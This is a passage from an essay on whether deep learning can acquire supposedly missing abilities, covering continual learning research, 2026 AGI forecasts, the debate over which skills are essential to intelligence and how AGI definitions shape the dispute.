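| Continual learning | Saved notes help somewhat, but most models' weights stay fixed after release | Open |

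These verdicts depend on the short definitions. A broader definition of mathematical reasoning might include choosing which questions to ask, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The eleven abilities are not a random sample, so the share overcome is weak evidence about the rest of the list.

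Reinterpretation and continual learning both involve memory. In their map, Cremer and Whittlestone identified flexible memory, which means storing knowledge so that the system can retrieve and update it, as one of two abilities likely to make many others possible, and that part of the map has held up well. They reasoned that a system must find and change the knowledge it stored earlier before it can reinterpret that knowledge or keep learning from new data.

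### Continual learning

Continual learning means improving through experience over a long period while keeping useful earlier knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes it with an update rule:

(θ, s) → (θ′, s′), given new experience e

θ is the model's weights, and s is everything the system stores outside them, such as notes, files and reusable programs. In most deployed language models the weights stay fixed (θ′ = θ), so all lasting learning has to go into s.

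*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few minutes but cannot form new lasting memories. Retraining the model on the old and new data together works, but it costs too much to do often. Training on the new data alone is cheaper but tends to destroy old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers described as early as 1989.

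A network with two weights shows how learning one task can disrupt another. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights equally until w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Task B is to output 1 for the input (1, 0). Training on it raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A has risen from 1 to 1.5.

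The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would solve both tasks, and training that alternates between them approaches these values. Training on task B alone does not push w₂ down. Replay, which mixes in old examples, is therefore an effective remedy, but choosing what to replay is hard for a model trained on trillions of words.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-classification tasks in succession. Accuracy on new tasks declined until the networks did no better than a single-layer network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a few little-used units. Sequoia Capital quotes Sutton as saying that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but nobody has yet shown this for a leading language model.

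### Learning from notes and transcripts

A system whose weights stay fixed can still keep a record of its work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in six areas, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, the system answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables had cryptic names, and some prices were in cents and others in dollars. A system that learned these quirks early could answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the experimenters changed the table names and formats, which made some of the old knowledge wrong.

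To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with its past experience and again with a fresh start on every question:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the complete record of its earlier work in view, had a gain of 25.4%, about the same as a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it. The same model with a notepad it had to maintain itself reached 18.2%, and a more elaborate memory system reached 8.6% at a higher cost than any other. Models often held on to early wrong beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. No system could reach 100%, because even a perfect learner has to spend some effort finding the quirks, but 25.4% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

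In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that experience with earlier problems helped agents start faster but rarely led them to a better solution. Five agents built machine-learning models for series of related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and another started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced copies were still ahead. The result might differ with longer or harder problems, since half an hour was evidently enough for the fresh copies to catch up.

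The *Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, like those a person might receive in one job. An agent had to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Code with Opus 5, even with feedback and a second attempt, passed only 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

These figures are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete 24% of the series in full and pass 46% of all assignments, because each failure forfeits the rest of that series. The results therefore fit an agent that neither improves nor gets worse, or one whose learning just keeps up with rising difficulty. Only a comparison with a fresh start, like the one Asawa and colleagues made, can distinguish these two cases.

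### Changing the weights after release

Several groups are trying to let deployed models keep learning by updating their weights. Behrouz and colleagues' method alternates between a waking phase, in which the model takes in new information, and a sleeping phase. During sleep, the method activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing parts of the network have recently learned, so that old knowledge stays undisturbed. The model then "dreams" by generating its own practice material and learning from it by reinforcement. The method helped in experiments on absorbing new facts and on learning tasks in sequence. But models in use remain largely static, as Google Research's *The sleep framework* acknowledged in October 2026.

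*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a second network that turns a user's facts and corrections into temporary adjustments to the main network's weights, and keeps revising these adjustments as the conversation continues. The paper includes a plan for testing whether this works better than leaving the same information in the prompt.

Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, already updates a commercial model this way, at least in a limited sense. It collects billions of tokens of interactions with users, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It can release a new version every five hours, so a deployed model's weights don't have to stay fixed. However, the model learns slowly from a whole population of users, whereas an employee can be told once that a particular client hates phone calls and still remember it next year.

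All these methods except the self-editing model use gradient descent on neural networks, so a success would count in the optimists' favour under Cremer's definition. The pessimists' best point is that researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years, and no efficient, general cure is in wide use. For most of that time, though, few people had a commercial reason to want one. Of the abilities in the table, continual learning seems the most likely to need a new idea before deep learning can acquire it efficiently enough for practical use, but nothing suggests that it is impossible in principle.

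### Forecasts in late 2026

Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models are much less useful than they seem because they lack certain learning abilities. On 13 November 2026, he said he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

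The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving famous open problems. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models do well, because a researcher can try many combinations of known ideas and measure which work. There is also evidence that AI progress is already accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of its own AI.

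This forecast is compatible with the view that deep learning needs new ideas. Patel still thinks that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and remarks that GPT-6 cannot take over a video editor's job, but expects automated researchers to find whatever is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project similarly expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once AI does the research.

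In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that runaway progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could keep making large gains with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil sees too little evidence that such gains would continue over many orders of magnitude. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam by the end of 2027.

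## Whether these skills are essential to intelligence

Optimists can argue that intelligence does not require every human skill, so they do not have to show that deep learning can acquire them all. Whether this argument works depends on what "essential" means.

### Three senses of "essential"

Someone who calls a skill essential to intelligence may mean any of three things:

- The skill is part of what intelligence is. A system without it is not intelligent by definition, just as a married man is not a bachelor.
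- Every route to intelligence requires the skill. The definition does not mention it, but no system can do without it, just as no car can run without a source of energy.
- Humans happen to rely on the skill. Other minds might manage without it, just as they might count in eights instead of tens.

| Claim about the skill | What follows if deep learning cannot acquire it |
|---|---|
| Part of what intelligence is | Its systems will not count as intelligent, but they might still do everything people do |
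| Required by every route | Its systems will fall short in what they can do |
| Humans rely on it | Nothing directly: machines would have to do the same work in another way |

Cremer's pessimists expected deep learning to fall short of what people can do, so their argument required that every way of matching human abilities depend on the skill deep learning is said to lack. But they often argued from studies of animals and people, which directly support only the claim that animals and people rely on that skill.

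### The ingredients of human learning

Brenden Lake and three colleagues made the best-known case of this kind in 2017, when they listed what they considered the core ingredients of human learning. Infants have an intuitive physics, which leads them to expect, for example, that solid objects won't pass through each other. They also have an intuitive psychology, which leads them to see other people as having goals. Later learning adds causal models of how things work, builds new concepts from old parts, and gets faster as experience with one task helps with the next.

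Their main example was *Frostbite*, an old video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A deep network trained on 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. A later network eventually beat the gamer, but after its first five hours it played hardly better than random. Two of the researchers watched an expert for two minutes and matched the gamer's score within 20 minutes of practice.

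People can also change their goal without retraining. Someone who knows the game can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points. Lake and colleagues inferred that people learn a model of the game that they can use for any goal, whereas the network had learned only which moves earn points.

They left open whether the ingredients are innate or learned, and said that their argument had little bearing on AI research that does not try to imitate people. Their evidence shows that humans rely on these ingredients. They advised engineers to try them, but did not claim that intelligence always requires them.

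The best models now learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as people, and they accept new goals in plain English. This shows that designers did not have to build these skills in. The skills may still be essential to intelligence, because the models may have acquired versions of them in training.

### The map of dependencies

Cremer and Whittlestone's map seems closer to what pessimists need, because it concerns which abilities make others possible. Its arrows connect abilities that Cremer's experts had found missing. One chain leads from forming abstract concepts, through positing unobservable things, to reasoning about causes. The arrows to grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation start from "symbol-like representations", the map's name for abstract, discrete and disentangled representations.

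However, an arrow on Cremer and Whittlestone's map means only that progress on one ability makes progress on the other more likely. Even if every arrow is right, a system might still learn grammar without symbol-like representations. They offered the map only to illustrate a method, as one of many possible maps, and recommended that groups of experts draw others and compare them.

Language models handle grammar with representations that are only partly symbol-like. The arrows were therefore wrong if they mean that grammar needs clean, discrete symbols, but they may well be right if they mean that it needs some form of abstraction.

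### Aeroplanes and birds

Optimists often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. They say machines may likewise become intelligent in a different way from people.

The physics of flight makes the comparison more precise. To stay level, a winged aircraft has to produce enough lift to balance its weight:

weight = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the shape and angle of the wing. Feathers and flapping do not appear in the equation, so they are only the way birds fly, whereas every winged aircraft needs lift. Someone who had only watched birds could not have known which of these features an engineer could leave out.

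The comparison with flight therefore supports both sides. Some human skills may be incidental to intelligence, as feathers are to flight, while others may be essential, as lift is. Telling them apart takes a theory. Aerodynamics provides one for flight, but there is little comparable for intelligence. The closest thing in the debate is Richens and Everitt's theorem that any agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Like the lift equation, the theorem gives a requirement but not a way to meet it. No known theorem shows that disentangled representations or built-in symbols are required, and capable models that lack a separate neuron for each factor are evidence that strict disentanglement is not always necessary.

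The comparison also requires agreement on the goal. An aeroplane can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, but it cannot land on a twig or feed itself. Whether aeroplanes have matched birds depends on which of these abilities people care about.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Anything that stays in the air by its own power is flying, however it does so, but some ways of producing intelligent behaviour seem not to count as intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argued for this distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using an imaginary machine that holds conversations by typing.

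The machine's programmers first list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only a limited number of words in an hour. When someone types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the person then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is over.

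Block's machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. But in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

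An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block's own rough estimate assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. This is a good answer about definitions, but real systems have limited storage. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores about 10¹³ bits, so it can hold only a vanishingly small fraction of those conversations. If it replies sensibly in conversations that nobody anticipated, it must be doing more than looking up answers. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence of intelligence even if it is not what intelligence consists of.

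Another objection, made in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's lack of intelligence would show in what it writes, not only in how it works. For instance, it might know nothing about this morning's news. Block had anticipated that example and replied that a castaway who has missed 25 years of news is still intelligent.

The thought experiment gives pessimists only limited support. Block also imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. So a system's inner workings can disqualify it from being intelligent, but they don't have to resemble a human's.

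Block suggested that the machine in his thought experiment may lack general principles for learning and solving problems. This is close to saying that it cannot generalise, since it can do only what its programmers provided for. Under Chollet's definition, a table of stored answers does not count as intelligence either. Of the skills in this debate, generalisation therefore has the strongest case for being part of intelligence. Block's thought experiment gives no reason to think that grammar, symbols or disentangled representations are also part of it.

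### Mistakes that people make too

Sometimes the optimist's best reply is that people also lack the skill, at least in the ideal form that pessimists describe. In logic, for example, the argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. An ideal reasoner would ignore the fact that whales don't walk when judging the argument's validity, but people find it hard to ignore such facts.

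In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with language models that are now several generations old. Both judged arguments more accurately when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid argument had an unbelievable one. In a 1983 study they cite, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if they believed the conclusion.

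Another test used a classic puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to check that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The correct choice is the D and the 7, but many people choose the D and the 3. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such puzzles right. People often do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, although the logic is the same. The larger models also did better with realistic rules, and were generally more accurate than the human participants.

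*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) later found a cause for this bias inside language models. A model's internal activity had one direction for "valid" and another for "true", and the two were quite similar. Pushing the activity along the "true" direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid. Separating the two directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy, so in this case the entangled representation had been making the model less accurate.

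The harm largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When they answered immediately, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B recognised at least 97% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. With written reasoning, both recognised about 93% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. People may also benefit from extra thought, since those who took longest over the card puzzle in Lampinen and colleagues' study did somewhat better.

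The bias also varies widely between models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. The gap ranged from under two points for the best models to 46.9 for the worst.

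People's logical reasoning also depends on content, so these results defeat the argument that this dependence makes deep learning fall short of human intelligence. But people can also catch their mistakes by writing arguments down, checking each other's work and inventing formal logic. Science depends on these methods more than on any one person's reasoning. A machine that made the same mistakes but couldn't correct them would not match human reasoning, so a fair comparison should include this ability to correct mistakes.

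### Thinking without language

There is direct evidence that intelligence does not require some of these skills. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024), reviews the evidence about language. Brain scans show that a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds strongly when people understand or produce sentences but little when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what another person believes.

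Brain damage is a stronger test than brain scans of whether reasoning depends on language, because a scan can show that an area is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. Some people with severe aphasia, usually after a stroke, can hardly speak or understand sentences but can still do sums, play chess, and reason about causes and other people's beliefs. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities speak grammatically but have great difficulty reasoning.

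This is good evidence that reasoning does not consist of using language. However, the patients learned most of what they know before their illness, much of it through conversation and reading. Deaf children who encounter sign language late are slower to understand that others can hold false beliefs, which suggests that language helps some kinds of thinking to develop. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language is vital for passing knowledge on. A society would therefore need language to discover calculus, even if a person may not need it to think a particular thought.

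The finding is of limited use to either side of the debate about deep learning, because language is one of the things current models do best. They may even depend on it more than people do, since they usually write their chains of thought in words. To solve long problems, though, they need intermediate steps, which could in principle be in some other notation.

### Intelligence without representation

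Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, questioned whether intelligence needs internal models of the world at all. Robots of the 1980s typically used their sensors to build a detailed model of their surroundings, then planned a route through it before moving. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks described robots with several layers of simple behaviour, each connecting sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. No layer kept a central map, because the robot could always sense its surroundings again.

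Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move about and survive in a changing world, but comparatively little time to add language and logic. Brooks inferred that moving and perceiving were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once they were in place. Brooks mocked researchers who started with reasoning by comparing them to engineers from the 1890s who spend a few hours in the cabin of a modern airliner, then go home and try to achieve flight by copying the seats and windows.

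David Kirsh replied the same year, in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, that many human activities require concepts, unlike an insect's. Someone drawing up next year's budget, for example, cannot observe next year. Brooks's approach works well when sensors can detect the relevant facts, as they can for a robot vacuum cleaner, but much paid work depends on facts that sensors cannot detect.

The order in which machines acquired skills also counts against Brooks. Language models proved famous theorems before robots could reliably tidy an ordinary house, so at least one route to advanced reasoning does not begin with moving and perceiving. Brooks's robots show only that some useful behaviour needs no central, explicit model. This weakens the case for built-in symbols but leaves open whether more demanding tasks need abstract representations. It also does not show that intelligence can do without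 representations in the broad sense used for neural networks, where any pattern of activity that encodes an input counts.

### How definitions decide the dispute

The budget example counts against Brooks only if intelligence includes drawing up budgets. Much of the dispute about essential skills is about such choices of what to count as intelligence. AI researchers have made those choices largely without consulting psychology, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), although psychologists have long been defining and measuring general intelligence in people.

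One could define machine intelligence by economic performance. High-level machine intelligence, the standard in Cremer's interviews, is close to this because it covers only the abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Language is clearly essential by such a standard, since much paid work consists of reading, writing and talking. But a system would not have to learn grammar from as few words as a child hears, because employers don't care how much text it needed.

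The other option is to measure machines against the full range of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include the pessimist Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Bengio. They took ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, from a leading psychological theory. That theory is based on a century of data about which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people.

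| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores are out of date. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for working out unstated rules from feedback, which the best models now do very well in games. But the table still shows how much the answer depends on the definition of intelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. A system could transform science and still not meet the definition because it can't remember earlier conversations. The tests measure what a system does and not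 how it does it, so disentangled representations earn no points.

The list is too broad to be an account of what intelligence is. A deaf person would lose most or all of the points for hearing, yet nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. The list is better understood as a description of what typical educated adults can do, and some of its entries may be no more essential to intelligence than feathers are to flight.

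Adding up the points raises a further difficulty, because it lets a strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises this and uses a family of averages instead. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, then

average = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. The lower p is, the more a weak ability pulls down the result. As p approaches 0, a zero on any one ability brings the average to zero, so GPT-5 scores zero overall because it scores zero on long-term memory. Combining results over a range of p values gives it about 24%. Choosing p therefore means deciding how essential each ability is, which cannot be determined from the scores.

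Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but with no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also count only 100% as AGI, which in effect makes every ability on the list essential. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet this definition, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile.

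### Moving the goalposts

If people can choose the definition of intelligence, they can also change it when a machine is about to meet it. In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accused sceptics of playing a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. By his account, each time AI does something dramatic, they say nobody ever doubted it could, then name something else that would change their minds.

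Aaronson's own test is how people would have reacted to today's news 20 years ago. Aaronson writes that in 2006 even the most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI began solving the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The week before the post appeared, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of them, built on human mathematicians' work. The solution shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

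Sceptics reply that a test may turn out to have been a poor measure of intelligence once a machine passes it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. The computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess, so it was right to revise the test rather than call the computer intelligent. Block gives an even simpler example, a short program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

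Both sides can be right, since some revisions are justified and others are excuses. A sceptic who rejects a test that a system has passed should explain how the system could pass without the skill, then show that it fails when that shortcut is removed. Critics of the Winograd schemas did this in 2019 by showing that networks scored lower on puzzles with fewer accidental clues. Nobody has done it for the mathematical proofs of 2026. A long proof that a program has checked is an example of reasoning in many steps, so anyone who said that deep learning could not do this should admit they were wrong. They can still doubt that it learns efficiently or copes with messy problems, but they should not claim that these were their only doubts all along.

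Optimists can also change the standard for AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra, without defining AGI. Marcus objected within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester also criticises Marcus for helping to write a definition of AGI and then arguing from a list of ten other requirements, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

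One remedy is to fix in advance the tasks that a system must be able to do, but not the questions used to test it. Hendrycks and colleagues do this, and let testers use the best examples available at the time. They usually treat success on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Testers can then replace a set that models have memorised without changing what counts as success.
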